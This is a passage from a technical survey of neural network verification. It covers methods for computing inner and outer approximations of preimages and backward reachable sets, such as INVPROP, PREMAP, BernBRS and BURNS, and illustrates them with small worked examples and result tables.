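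*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses zonotopes, which are projections of a higher-dimensional cube. Passing a zonotope through the network changes the projection but not the cube. An inequality on the output therefore becomes an inequality on the cube's coordinates, which restricts the input. The method needs only matrix operations, and the verifier repeats it on the reduced input set. In their worked example with two inputs, a single pass cuts the input set to an eighth of its area.

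Its weakness is that it encloses each relu between two parallel lines. In the small network with the target f(x) ≤ −1.25, the lines for the two relus have slopes of 1/2 and −1/2 in x. These slopes cancel, so the output bound does not depend on x and the method excludes nothing from [−3, 3]. INVPROP finds the exact answer because it can give the two relus different slopes.

INVPROP's dual bound applies to ReLU networks and relaxes each neuron separately. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, extend it to other activation functions and to inequalities that link several neurons. Their method computes joint bounds only for the two or three neurons that seem to cause the most looseness. They added it to Marabou, another verifier, where it settled 301 of 344 robustness questions, compared with 202 for standard Marabou and 94 for a version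 that computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons. They did not compare it with α,β-CROWN or test it on control systems.

### One convex set

INVPROP's basic form returns a single convex set, and more iterations cannot overcome this limit. The preimage of the original unsafe region U = [1.25, 1.5] has a piece at each end of the domain, so even the best half-spaces exclude none of the domain.

A preimage in one piece can cause the same trouble if it is not convex. Kotha and colleagues tested a small classifier with two inputs that should recognise when an input is unlike its training data. They enclosed the non-convex set of inputs that it accepts as familiar, using 40 half-planes. The volume ratios separate the error due to convexity from the error due to relaxation:

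| Method | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixed-integer program, one convex set | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one convex set | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, one convex set in each of four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

Even with exact minimisation, a single convex set is 47% too large. INVPROP's relaxation adds considerably to that excess but runs about 400 times faster. Dividing the input space into four parts gives a tighter result than the exact method does with one set, in less than 1% of its time. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on PREMAP that INVPROP has no elaborate strategy for choosing where to divide and does not extend directly to inner approximations.

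## Splitting the state space, and sets guaranteed to reach the target

One convex set cannot describe a preimage made of several separate pieces, so the analyst splits the domain and handles each part on its own. For the earlier network f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) − 1.5, with D = [−3, 3] and U = [1.25, 1.5], a single split at 0 is enough to recover the preimage exactly. Over [0, 3] the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so CROWN has nothing to relax and its bounds equal f(x) = x − 1.5. The condition f(x) ≥ 1.25 then gives [2.75, 3]. The same steps on [−3, 0] give [−3, −2.75].

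The split can also be at a point other than 0. After a split at 1, [1, 3] still gives [2.75, 3]. Over [−3, 1] both neurons are undecided, and their upper lines add up to the bound f(x) ≤ −x/2, which leaves [−3, −2.5]. Both neurons are decided over this interval, so a second pass, as in DRIP, returns [−3, −2.75].

### The split-and-classify loop

When the analyst doesn't know where to split, a loop can find out. It starts with the whole domain as one box and does the following with each box, where U is the set Hy + d ≤ 0:

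1. Compute lower and upper bounds on every entry of Hf(x) + d over the box.
2. If the lower bound of some entry is above zero, no state in the box leads to U. Discard the box.
3. If the upper bounds of all entries are at most zero, every state in the box leads to U. Accept the box.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two and start again with each half.

The loop stops when no boxes remain to check or time runs out. The accepted boxes form an inner approximation of the preimage, and the accepted and undecided boxes together form an outer one. Set inversion, an older technique from interval analysis (which computes with guaranteed ranges instead of single numbers), has the same structure.

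The table shows the results of running the loop on the right half of the small network's domain with the crudest available bounds, found by adding the separate ranges of the relus.

| Box | Bounds on f | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | [−1.5, 1.5] | Split |
| [0, 1.5] | [−1.5, 0] | Discard |
| [1.5, 3] | [0, 1.5] | Split |
| [1.5, 2.25] | [0, 0.75] | Discard |
| [2.25, 3] | [0.75, 1.5] | Split |
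| [2.25, 2.625] | [0.75, 1.125] | Discard |
| [2.625, 3] | [1.125, 1.5] | Split |
| [2.625, 2.8125] | [1.125, 1.3125] | Undecided |
| [2.8125, 3] | [1.3125, 1.5] | Accept |

The inner approximation is now [2.8125, 3] and the outer one is [2.625, 3], while the true piece is [2.75, 3]. Repeated halving never splits at exactly 2.75, so one undecided box always remains, and each further split halves its width.

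The undecided boxes have to cover the whole boundary of the preimage, which takes more boxes as the number of state variables n grows. Halving the boxes' width in every direction halves their total volume but multiplies their number by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. That factor is 2 for a pendulum and 32 for a quadrotor with six state variables. The methods below avoid much of this growth by keeping linear bounds for each part instead of only a yes-or-no answer. Linear bounds can cut a box along a slanted line, and they were exact for the small network after one split.

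### PREMAP

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses linear bounds to approximate the preimage with polytopes. For each part of the domain, bound propagation gives one linear function below each entry of Hf(x) + d and another above it. The states in that part where all the upper functions are at most zero form a polytope inside the preimage. The states where all the lower functions are at most zero form a polytope that contains all of the preimage within that part. Combining the parts gives a union of polytopes that do not overlap. Each run of PREMAP computes either the inner or the outer union.

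A verifier that answers yes-or-no questions chooses its relaxation to improve the worst case. PREMAP chooses it to improve the volume of the polytope. The small network shows the difference even without a split. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the lower lines of its two relus, CROWN gives

f(x) ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x − 1.5.

The common CROWN rule sets both slopes to 0 here, which makes the bound −1.5 everywhere. This bound cannot show that any state reaches U, so the inner approximation is empty. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is x − 1.5, which is at least 1.25 on [2.75, 3]. This certifies half of the preimage, and by symmetry, setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 certifies the other half.

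PREMAP searches for such slopes by gradient ascent. It draws random states from the part, estimates the polytope's volume from how many fall inside, and smooths the count so that it has a gradient. The samples only affect which slopes PREMAP chooses, and the polytopes are sound whichever it chooses.

PREMAP also uses samples to choose where to split. It picks the part with the largest estimated volume difference between the approximation and the true preimage, then either halves the range of one input or splits an undecided relu into its "on" and "off" cases. The relu is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. In the small network, splitting the first neuron is the same as splitting D at 0.

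The information gained by splitting on one neuron has to be used for the other neurons too. Suppose the first neuron is on but the algorithm still assumes that the second one ranges from −3 to 3. The upper bound on f is then x + (3 − x)/2 − 1.5 = x/2, and the outer approximation is [2.5, 3]. It becomes exact only when the algorithm detects that the second neuron must now be off. One remedy is to add the condition "this neuron is on" to the bound with an adjustable weight, as INVPROP does with the inequalities that define U. Zhang and colleagues added such weights to an earlier version of PREMAP and report precision gains of up to 58.6% on average for a handwritten-digit image task. Better rules for choosing which input to split cut the time needed for the same precision to 49.7% of its previous value.

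Volume is a sensible objective for describing a preimage but not always for proving safety. A thin sliver of possibly unsafe states next to the initial set I adds little volume, so PREMAP may first refine large parts far from I. An analyst who only wants to prove I safe would do better to refine the parts that overlap it.

PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP, mainly reduces the number of parts. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that propagates bounds after every split, a better rule for choosing the neuron, and sampling that adapts to the part. The paper reports that PREMAP2 is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks with trained policies. In tests of whether a sticker covering part of an image could change a classifier's answer, PREMAP2 finished three times as many of the non-trivial cases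 within the time limit. It can also handle convolutional networks, which PREMAP could not because they have far more undecided neurons. In the control tasks, the network analysed is a policy, not a model that predicts the next state.

### BernBRS: inner and outer sets from one run

PREMAP's published form is for ReLU networks. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, apply the split-and-classify loop to networks whose activations are polynomials. Each hidden neuron has its own trained polynomial of degree m, written with m + 1 coefficients c₀, …, cₘ over an interval [l, u]:

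σ(v) = Σᵢ cᵢ · (m choose i) · (v − l)ⁱ (u − v)ᵐ⁻ⁱ / (u − l)ᵐ.

Over the interval, the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest of these Bernstein coefficients. If the coefficients never decrease from one to the next, the polynomial never decreases either. A short computation gives new coefficients for any smaller interval, and these fit the curve more closely.

The model f(x) = x² on [−3, 3] has one such neuron. For the target [7.5625, 9], its preimage is [−3, −2.75] ∪ [2.75, 3], the same as before. Over the whole domain the Bernstein coefficients are 9, −9 and 9, which bound f only between −9 and 9 and so exclude nothing. BernBRS then splits the neuron's input range at the polynomial's turning point, 0. On [0, 3] the coefficients are 0, 0 and 9, so f never decreases there and the algorithm can invert it. Repeated halving locates the point where f reaches 7.5625, which gives [2.75,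 3], rounded very slightly outward to keep the result sound.

In a larger network, each part of the search consists of a box of inputs and an interval for every neuron. BernBRS alternates two passes over it:

- The forward pass bounds each layer from the one before and encloses each polynomial between two parallel lines. Combining these lines gives linear bounds on Hf(x) + d.
- The backward pass starts from the inequalities of U and narrows the intervals layer by layer, inverting every neuron that the coefficients prove to be monotone. It ends with a smaller input box.

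BernBRS's backward pass uses the unsafe region to tighten the neurons' bounds, as INVPROP does, but with interval arithmetic instead of optimisation. After a few rounds, BernBRS discards, accepts or splits the part of the state space it is examining. When the budget runs out, it uses the linear bounds to extract an inner and an outer piece from each undecided part, so one run gives both inner and outer approximations.

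Because each neuron's lines are parallel, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on an output quantity is the same for every x in the part. This gap equals the sum, over all neurons, of the distance between a neuron's lines times the size of that neuron's effect on the output. BernBRS can therefore compute exactly how much each neuron contributes to the gap. Halving a neuron's interval reduces the distance between its lines to about a quarter, so the expected gain is three quarters of its contribution. The algorithm estimates the gain from halving each input in a similar way and compares the best options.

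### How far BernBRS scales

The experiments use two ratios, both equal to 1 for a perfect result. The inner ratio is the volume of the inner set divided by the true volume. The outer ratio is the true volume divided by the volume of the outer set.

Albool and Shoukry first ran 859 tests on random, untrained networks with two inputs, up to six layers deep and 500 neurons wide. No sampled point contradicted either approximation. On some networks the inner ratio was at least 0.97 and the outer ratio at least 0.98. Both ratios fell for wider and deeper networks under a small budget, but allowing 32,000 parts raised them back to 0.90.

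The second experiment used image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs and up to 2.3 million parameters. The domain was a small box around a test image, and the target was a confidence level that about half of the box reaches, so an outer ratio of 0.5 means that the method excluded nothing. The table gives averages over three images for networks with four hidden layers, where each pixel could vary by 8/255 of its range in either direction. The first kind of training forces every activation to be increasing, and the second minimises a worst-case loss.

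| Images | Training | Neurons per layer | Inner ratio | Outer ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Increasing activations | 100 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 16 s |
| Handwritten digits | Increasing activations | 500 | 0.482 | 0.625 | 73 s |
| Handwritten digits | Worst-case loss | 100 | 0.700 | 0.829 | 19 s |
| Handwritten digits | Worst-case loss | 500 | 0.141 | 0.548 | 63 s |
| Small colour photos | Increasing activations | 100 | 0.649 | 0.741 | 15 s |
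| Small colour photos | Increasing activations | 500 | 0.476 | 0.681 | 137 s |
| Small colour photos | Worst-case loss | 100 | 0.246 | 0.572 | 14 s |
| Small colour photos | Worst-case loss | 500 | 0.018 | 0.508 | 88 s |

If the true share is exactly half, the first row leaves about 38% of the box undecided and the last row about 98%. The method runs on networks with millions of parameters, but how much of the box it decides depends heavily on how the network was trained. Using an increasing activation function helps at large widths, probably because the backward pass can then invert every neuron.

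Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with an adapted version of the approach of Rober and colleagues, which splits only the inputs and bounds each part with CROWN. Given about the same time, the adapted method found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. This shows that splitting only the inputs fails when there are hundreds of them. The comparison leaves out INVPROP and PREMAP, which also splits neurons, because both are methods for ReLU networks, so it does not show that BernBRS beats PREMAP.

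The classifiers are also an easier case than a dynamics model in that their input boxes are narrow, whereas a backward analysis starts from the whole operating domain. To use BernBRS on a learned dynamics model, an engineer has to train the model with Bernstein activations, or train a Bernstein copy and bound the difference between the two. Without that bound, a guarantee for the copy does not extend to the original. Albool and Shoukry make this clear for a copy of part of TinyBERT, a small language model that judges the sentiment of sentences. With BernBRS, they proved that 6,320 of 6,321 word substitutions leave the copy's judgement unchanged. The original model agreed on all 6,321, but this was only a test of those words.

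### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Input splits get weaker as the number of inputs d grows. Suppose all d inputs contribute equally to the range of every neuron. Halving one input then shrinks each neuron's range by a factor of 1 − 1/(2d), and the distance between its lines by the square of that factor. With BernBRS's estimates, the gap between the upper and lower bounds falls as follows:

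| Number of inputs | Reduction of the gap from halving one input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 17 | 5.8% |
| 784 | 0.13% |

A neuron split removes three quarters of one neuron's contribution to the gap. If 400 neurons contribute equally, that is 0.19% of the gap, which is more than an input split removes with 784 inputs but far less than it removes with 17 or fewer. With equal contributions, the two kinds of split remove the same amount when there are about a third more inputs than neurons. Real contributions are uneven, which makes splitting the few neurons that contribute most more effective.

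Halving a neuron's interval works less well in high dimension. A neuron in the first layer adds up many inputs, and it reaches the ends of its range only if nearly all of them take extreme values together. With 1,024 inputs of similar weight, almost all states fall within the middle 9% of the range. Halving the range leaves nearly all of them in one part, with an interval still much wider than necessary. BernBRS instead restricts the neuron to four standard deviations either side of its mean and puts the two nearly empty tails into separate parts. It can do this for p neurons at once and create at most 2p + 1 parts, whereas treating every combination separately would create 3ᵖ. The restriction is worthwhile only if it at least halves the interval, which for a first-layer neuron requires more than 21 inputs.

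Most learned dynamics models have fewer state variables than that, so input splits suit them better. In BernBRS's study of a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, 99.6% of the splits were on inputs. Input splits also produce boxes, which can serve as cells of a finite abstraction, whereas splits on deeper neurons produce irregular regions. The number of boxes is still an obstacle, because halving each of six state variables three times gives 262,144 boxes, though a loop that discards most of the domain early visits far fewer. Björklund and colleagues consider input splitting impractical beyond low-dimensional problems, so they focus on ReLU splits.

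### Inner sets for feedback loops: BURNS

A goal such as the charging dock calls for inner sets. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes such sets for nonlinear neural feedback loops with an idea from robustness checking. A robustness checker starts from a picture that a classifier labels "cat" and looks for the closest image with a different label. The classifier labels every image closer than that one "cat", so any smaller ball around the picture is an inner approximation of the preimage of "cat".

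BURNS replaces the picture with a state that leads to the goal, and the other labels with everything outside the goal. In the small network, let U be the goal and start at x = 2.9. The closest state in D that misses U lies just below 2.75, 0.15 away, so every state in D less than 0.15 away reaches the goal. This gives the whole right-hand piece except its endpoint 2.75. Starting at 2.8 gives only the states between 2.75 and 2.85, so the size of the set depends on the choice of centre.

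A mixed-integer program finds the state closest to the ball's center that misses the goal. It encodes the policy and an over-approximation of the dynamics, which includes every true successor and possibly some false ones. The false successors can only reduce the distance to the closest miss and shrink the ball, so the result stays sound. If the output in the example were known only to within 0.05, any state below 2.8 or above 2.95 might miss U. The largest safe ball would then be [2.8, 2.95], the same as the inner approximation found earlier for this error.

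Sidrane and Tumova prove that a system reaches its goal within k steps by checking that the initial set lies inside the union of the inner sets for steps 1 to k. Different initial states may arrive at different steps.

### Guessing a box and checking it forward

The other three methods, by Akinwande and colleagues, take a different route. They start from an outer box, computed with DRiPy for example, and propose a smaller box inside it. Then they run an ordinary forward analysis on the candidate. If the over-approximated set of its successors lies inside the goal, the candidate is a certified inner set. The guess can come from any heuristic because the forward check supplies the proof. The methods differ in how they guess:

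- SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides until the check succeeds, using a line search.
- CRISP samples states from the outer box, marks those that reach the goal as positive, and proposes the largest box inside the convex hull of the positive samples.
- CLEAN proposes the largest box that contains no negative sample. It needs a mixed-integer program, with binary variables that place each negative sample outside the box.

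If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the check, the method samples again inside that candidate, up to ten times.

On the small network with the whole domain as the outer box, SHARP finds nothing, because every box centred at 0 contains the state 0, which does not reach U. CRISP has positive samples at both ends of D, so their convex hull is almost all of D and its candidate fails. CLEAN can isolate one end, but its box may extend slightly below 2.75 to the nearest negative sample, so it can still fail the check. Splitting the domain at 0, which none of the three methods does, gives the outer boxes [−3, −2.75] and [2.75, 3], and both pass the forward check without shrinking.

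Akinwande and colleagues tested the methods on the three systems they used for DRiPy. The table gives the volume of the inner set five steps back from the goal (larger is better), with the computing time in brackets.

| System and layer width | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, 50 | 0.000635 (33 s) | 0.0000185 (7 s) | 0.000382 (9 s) | 0.00000241 (7 s) |
| TORA, 100 | 0.000635 (33 s) | 0.0000185 (7 s) | 0.000382 (9 s) | 0.00000240 (7 s) |
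| TORA, 200 | 0.000470 (66 s) | 0.0000766 (11 s) | 0.000384 (14 s) | 0.00000235 (10 s) |
| Unicycle, 250 | Zero volume (606 s) | 0.00588 (158 s) | 0.0194 (137 s) | 0.0167 (50 s) |
| Unicycle, 500 | Zero volume (1,524 s) | 0.00589 (126 s) | 0.0343 (117 s) | 0.0147 (36 s) |
| Unicycle, 1,000 | Zero volume (1,001 s) | 0.00585 (219 s) | 0.00859 (191 s) | 0.0161 (73 s) |
| Attitude, 32 | Zero volume (558 s) | 0.000131 (18,041 s) | 0.000686 (5,297 s) | 0.000405 (13,828 s) |
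| Attitude, 64 | Failed | 0.000131 (18,528 s) | 0.000668 (5,724 s) | 0.000447 (14,280 s) |
| Attitude, 128 | Failed | 0.000131 (17,834 s) | 0.000683 (5,401 s) | 0.000405 (13,455 s) |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA, though it took about four to five times as long as CRISP. On the other two systems it found no usable set. These results come from a reimplementation by Akinwande and colleagues, not Sidrane and Tumova's own code. On Attitude, they gave BURNS a coarser approximation of the dynamics because it otherwise timed out. They did not run the forward check on the BURNS sets, whose correctness depends on the construction being sound.

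The failure on Attitude comes mostly from the search for a starting state. BURNS sampled the whole six-dimensional operating domain, where even the maximum of 50 million samples gives only about 84 per unit of volume. At that density, a set the size of the one CRISP found would contain 0.06 samples on average. The true set is at least that large, but its actual size is unknown. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the much smaller outer box, so a tight outer approximation also makes the inner one easier to find.

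CRISP gave the largest certified set in eight of the nine cases, and CLEAN did in the ninth, the largest Unicycle policy. SHARP always returned a set, but usually a small one. On Attitude, SHARP took about five hours because every step of its line search needs another forward analysis.

All the certified sets are small compared with their goals. The goal boxes have volumes of 0.16 for TORA and 1 for Unicycle and Attitude. For the smallest policies, CRISP's sets have 0.24% of the goal's volume for TORA, 1.9% for Unicycle and 0.07% for Attitude. We can't tell how much each method misses without the volumes of the true sets. But to prove arrival, the whole set of possible states five steps before the deadline must fit inside one of the certified sets.

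## Going back more than one step

A state whose successor is outside the unsafe region U may still lead to U ten steps later, so a safety proof needs the backward reachable tube. Computing the tube requires repeating the one-step preimage computation, and errors from each step carry over to the next.

### The recursion and when it stops

Let B₀ = U, and let Bₖ₊₁ be the preimage of Bₖ, which is the set of all x in D with f(x) in Bₖ. Then Bₖ contains the states from which the model is in U after exactly k steps without leaving D on the way. The tube for a horizon of k steps is the union

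Tₖ = B₀ ∪ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₖ.

This holds for a fixed policy, and also for the may set when a disturbance acts. It can fail when a controller chooses its inputs to avoid U, as in Mitchell's example of the point on a line.

The recursion can stop once Bₖ₊₁ adds nothing to Tₖ. The preimage of Tₖ then lies inside Tₖ, so no state outside Tₖ has a successor in Tₖ. A trajectory that starts outside Tₖ therefore stays outside for as long as it remains in D, so a finite computation is enough to prove safety over an unlimited horizon.

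For the small network f(x) = |x| − 1.5 on D = [−3, 3] with U = [1.25, 1.5], B₂ is empty, as shown earlier, so the tube is complete after one step. The initial set I = [−1, 1] intersects neither U nor B₁ = [−3, −2.75] ∪ [2.75, 3]. Since f also maps D into itself, no trajectory from I ever enters U.

The sets need not become empty for the recursion to stop. With U = [−0.1, 0.1] instead, the same network gives

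- B₁ = [−1.6, −1.4] ∪ [1.4, 1.6],
- B₂ = [−3, −2.9] ∪ [−0.1, 0.1] ∪ [2.9, 3],
- B₃ = B₁.

The states 0 and −1.5 map to each other, so some trajectories return to U every second step and no Bₖ is empty. But B₃ adds no new states to the tube, so the tube stops growing after two steps.

For some models, the backward iteration never terminates. With x' = 2x, D = [−1, 1] and U = [0.5, 0.6], the preimages are [0.25, 0.3], [0.125, 0.15] and so on, and each one adds new states. The analyst then has to pick a finite horizon, and the guarantee covers only that many steps.

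Outer approximations can replace the exact sets, as long as each one contains the whole preimage of the one computed before it. Rober and colleagues used this approach on their quadrotor with six state variables. They planned to go six steps back, but the first outer approximation already lay inside the obstacle, so they could stop there.

However, stopping doesn't help if the enclosure is too loose. Keeping a single interval for the small network gives [−3, 3] for B₁. The preimage of D is D, so the recursion stops at once, but the tube contains I and therefore proves nothing about it.

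### One step at a time or several together

Rober and colleagues distinguish two ways of going back several steps. The *concrete* approach encloses B₁ in a simple shape, such as a box, then repeats the process with that shape as the new target. The *symbolic* approach puts the constraints of several steps into one optimisation problem and encloses only the set of starting states. For two steps, the problem has variables x, y and z with y = f(x), z = f(y) and z in U, and it minimises or maximises one coordinate of x.

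A model that rotates a two-dimensional state by 45° about the origin at every step shows how much the choice can matter. Let the target be the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, which has area 4, and let D be large. The first preimage is the same square rotated by 45°, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has area 8. The box's area doubles with each further step back, reaching 4,096 after ten steps. The true set after ten steps is the original square, and solving the joint problem gives it exactly. The one-step solver was also exact each time, so all the error comes from replacing each result with a box.

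A joint problem can also make a linear relaxation succeed where it would otherwise fail. If two copies of the small network run in sequence, the second copy's input lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Over that range the upper lines of its two relus add up to 1.5, so f(f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in D. The two-step preimage of U = [1.25, 1.5] is therefore empty, and so are all later ones. Only the first step remains to be proved, and a split at 0 is enough to prove it.

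The joint (symbolic) approach takes more computation than the concrete one. When the sets are boxes, both solve two problems per state variable for each step back. Each concrete problem contains one copy of the model, while the symbolic problem for step k contains k copies, so ten steps require 55 copies for each bound instead of 10. This is acceptable for linear programs. In a mixed-integer program, each copy also adds binary variables for its undecided relus, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Five joint steps with the largest TORA policy, which has 600 neurons, involve up to 3,000 relus. Rober and colleagues therefore solve their linear programs jointly and, by default, their mixed-integer programs one step at a time.

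Their HyBReach-LP algorithm builds the joint constraints into the first pass, whereas the earlier ReBReach-LP needed a second pass for them. On the double integrator, with all three algorithms running on the same faster code, they measured:

| Algorithm | Error at the last step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP, one step at a time | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP, joint | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP, joint in a second pass | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

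For linear programs of this size, then, the joint constraints cost almost nothing and remove four fifths of the error.

Hybrid methods use the concrete sets to make the joint problem easier. Any trajectory that is in U after k steps must pass through the enclosure of Bₖ₋₁ after one step, the enclosure of Bₖ₋₂ after two, and so on. Akinwande and colleagues therefore run the concrete approach first, then solve the joint problem with these enclosures in place of D. The smaller domains help for the same reasons as in DRiPy's repeated passes. Rober and colleagues instead insert a joint computation after every third concrete step. In their test on a nonlinear ground robot, the joint boxes were visibly tighter than the concrete ones, though both loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less like boxes.

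Neither paper measures how much its hybrid gains over a fully joint computation. Akinwande and colleagues report outer volumes only for five joint steps.

Joint computation weakens the stopping test. Take x' = 0.5x on D = [−10, 10] with U = [1, 1.1]. The true sets are [2, 2.2], [4, 4.4] and [8, 8.8]. Suppose a loose relaxation encloses the first in [2, 5], and a joint problem then finds the second exactly. The second enclosure lies inside the first, but stopping there would miss [8, 8.8]. The test is valid only if each enclosure contains the preimage of the previous enclosure, and [4, 4.4] does not contain the preimage of [2, 5], which is [4, 10]. After a joint computation, an analyst therefore has to run one more one-step check on the final union before claiming safety for all time. This check is unnecessary if an enclosure is empty, since the preimage of an empty set is empty.

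### Chaining the network with itself

Chaining k copies of f into one network, as Vincent and Schwager did for the 50-step pendulum model, gives another form of the joint problem, in which layers replace the variables for the intermediate states. Any method for computing one-step preimages can then compute k-step preimages without modification.

Kotha and colleagues did the same with INVPROP on the double integrator. One step of the policy and dynamics together is a three-layer network. The last layer of one copy and the first layer of the next are both linear, so they merge into one, and ten steps make 21 layers rather than 30. INVPROP's enclosures stayed tight at every step, while ReBReach-LP's became looser as the number of steps grew.

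Because the computation INVPROP needs grows with the square of the depth, one round on a ten-step chain takes about a hundred times as much computation as one round on a single step. To reduce this, when Kotha and colleagues add a copy to the front of the chain, they start from the neuron bounds already computed for the shorter chain. For a general learned model, this is sound only if the new copy's output stays in D, because the old bounds hold only for inputs in D. A plain chain doesn't guarantee this, so the analyst must either prove that f maps D into itself or require every intermediate state to lie in D.

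A chain of k copies also describes only the set after exactly k steps. To compute the tube, the analyst needs chains of every length up to the horizon, whereas the concrete approach already produces all the intermediate sets.

### How unions multiply

Exact methods and methods that split the domain keep a union of polytopes rather than one convex set. If f has p affine pieces on D and Bₖ consists of m polytopes, then each polytope has at most one preimage polytope under each piece, so Bₖ₊₁ has at most pm polytopes. If the target set is one polytope, there are at most pᵏ after k steps.

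A network with two relus can reach this limit:

f(x) = 1 − 2relu(x) − 2relu(−x) = 1 − 2|x|, on D = [−1, 1].

It maps each half of D onto the whole of D. Every interval therefore has two preimages, each half as long. The table shows the results for U = [0.5, 0.6] when the analyst keeps every piece and when the analyst encloses the pieces in a single interval after every step.

| Steps back | Exact pieces | Combined length of the pieces | Length of the single interval |
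|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 1.8125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 1.997 |

The domain has length 2, so after four steps the single interval excludes less than a tenth of it, although the true set covers only a twentieth. Solving the steps jointly doesn't help here, because the smallest interval containing the true set is just as long. Keeping two intervals, one on each side of zero, delays the loss of precision by one step.

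Merging pieces is always sound for an outer approximation, because it only adds states. It can be unsound for an inner approximation, because states in the gaps between pieces may not reach the target. To reduce the number of inner pieces, an analyst has to drop some, typically the smallest, and lose the states they covered.

A new piece that lies inside an enclosure from an earlier step can be dropped without loss, because the recursion has already gone back from those states or is about to. Many combinations of an affine piece and a polytope are also empty. That is why the ten-step van der Pol model had far fewer than 248¹⁰ affine pieces, and the preimage of a small U usually involves only some of the pieces that remain.

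HyBReach-LP avoids this growth. At each step, Rober and colleagues split the region into cells, enclose each cell's contribution in a box, and merge the boxes into one before going further back. This takes 2nrτ linear programs, where n is the number of state variables, r the number of cells and τ the number of steps, so the work grows linearly with the number of steps.

Merging also saves work within a step. If a cell's contribution cannot extend the merged box in some direction, the algorithm skips the linear program for that direction. It simulates random states and puts a box around those that reach the target. The final box must contain this sampled box, so the algorithm concentrates its splits on the cells furthest from it. On the quadrotor, the guided splits cut the time from 1,365 seconds to 28.

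This introduces an error that splitting cannot remove. Even with 100 × 100 cells at every step, the double integrator's enclosure was still larger than the smallest box around the true set. Rober and colleagues attribute the gap to trajectories that pass through the merged boxes without passing through the true sets inside them. Finer cells also help only at the step that uses them, because the algorithm relaxes the policy over the whole merged box before moving to earlier steps.

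### Contraction, expansion and error

Suppose an error moves the edge of the target by ε. For x' = 0.5x, each backward step doubles the error, so it reaches 1,024ε after ten steps. For x' = 2x, each backward step halves the error, but an error in the initial set doubles with each forward step and grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten.

Mitchell warns about this problem more generally. In a contracting system, nearby trajectories approach each other, so small errors fade in forward simulation. In reverse, the trajectories move apart and the errors grow. For an affine piece x ↦ Cx + d, a forward step multiplies an error by C, and a backward step multiplies it by C⁻¹, whose eigenvalues are the reciprocals of those of C. Mitchell stresses that the trouble comes from the backward set itself and not from the algorithm, so computing the set by running a forward algorithm on the reversed system leads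 to the same errors.

One of Mitchell's examples is a toggle circuit, whose output should switch at half the rate of its input. Earlier work had verified it with forward reachability, but the circuit contracts so strongly that errors in a backward computation could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within one short simulation. Another example is a block that rocks from one edge to the other and loses some of its motion at each impact. With a damping parameter of 0.8, a backward error grows by a factor of 1.25 per impact. For a soft block with a parameter of 0.001, the factor is 1,000. An engineer might well want the set of states from which the soft block settles upright, but a backward computation of that set would be dubious.

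The preimage under a relu network can be even more sensitive to small changes in the target, because the network can be constant on some of its affine pieces. With f(x) = relu(x) on [−3, 3], the preimage of [0.001, 1] is [0.001, 1], while the preimage of [0, 1] is [−3, 1]. Lowering the target's lower bound by 0.001 adds about half the domain to the preimage.

Mitchell analyzes rounding errors in continuous and hybrid systems, and he cautions that his analysis may not apply to discrete algorithms, which have a different kind of error. Whether it applies to sound enclosures depends on where the error enters.

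An error in the target itself is less serious than its growth suggests. Enlarging U by ε at each end and going back ten exact steps under x' = 0.5x gives a set that is too wide by 1,024ε at each end, but it contains exactly the states that the model takes to within ε of U. A forward analysis that checks its final set against the same enlarged U raises the same alarms. The error looks much larger in the backward set only because it is measured at the start of the trajectory instead of the end. This is true of any model, including the flat relu, whose extra states do land within 0.001 of the target.

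The method also adds errors of its own along the way. In a contracting model, the backward sets grow, so the verifier relaxes the network over wider regions, where the relaxation is looser. The forward sets shrink, so more neurons become decided. Mitchell notes that for the toggle circuit, over-approximation errors in the forward direction quickly become negligible.

The shape of the set can do even more damage when a model contracts in some directions and not in others. Let the state be the temperatures of two rooms that exchange heat:

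x₁' = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂, x₂' = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂.

At each step the average stays the same and the difference halves. Both rooms start between 19 and 21 degrees, and the unsafe region has both between 29 and 31. Going forward, each new temperature is an average of the old ones, so the box from 19 to 21 maps into itself and the system is safe for all time. Going backward, the difference doubles at each step, and so does the width of the box:

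| Steps back | Range for each room |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 to 32 |
| 2 | 26 to 34 |
| 3 | 22 to 38 |
| 4 | 14 to 46 |

The box for four steps contains the initial states, so the proof fails. The cause is the shape of the box, not numerical error. The true set is a long, thin strip along which the average stays between 29 and 31, and an axis-aligned box around it includes many states with other averages. A joint computation returns the same box, because some states with one room at 14 and the other at 46 do lead to U. A single slanted inequality, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 58, excludes the initial states at every step. This favours methods such as DRIP and INVPROP, which can use slanted half-spaces, over those that keep boxes.

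So Mitchell's warning also applies to sound enclosures, but the consequence is different. Rounding can make an ordinary backward set wrong, while a sound method that also rounds its bounds outward gives an enclosure that stays correct but can grow until it covers D.

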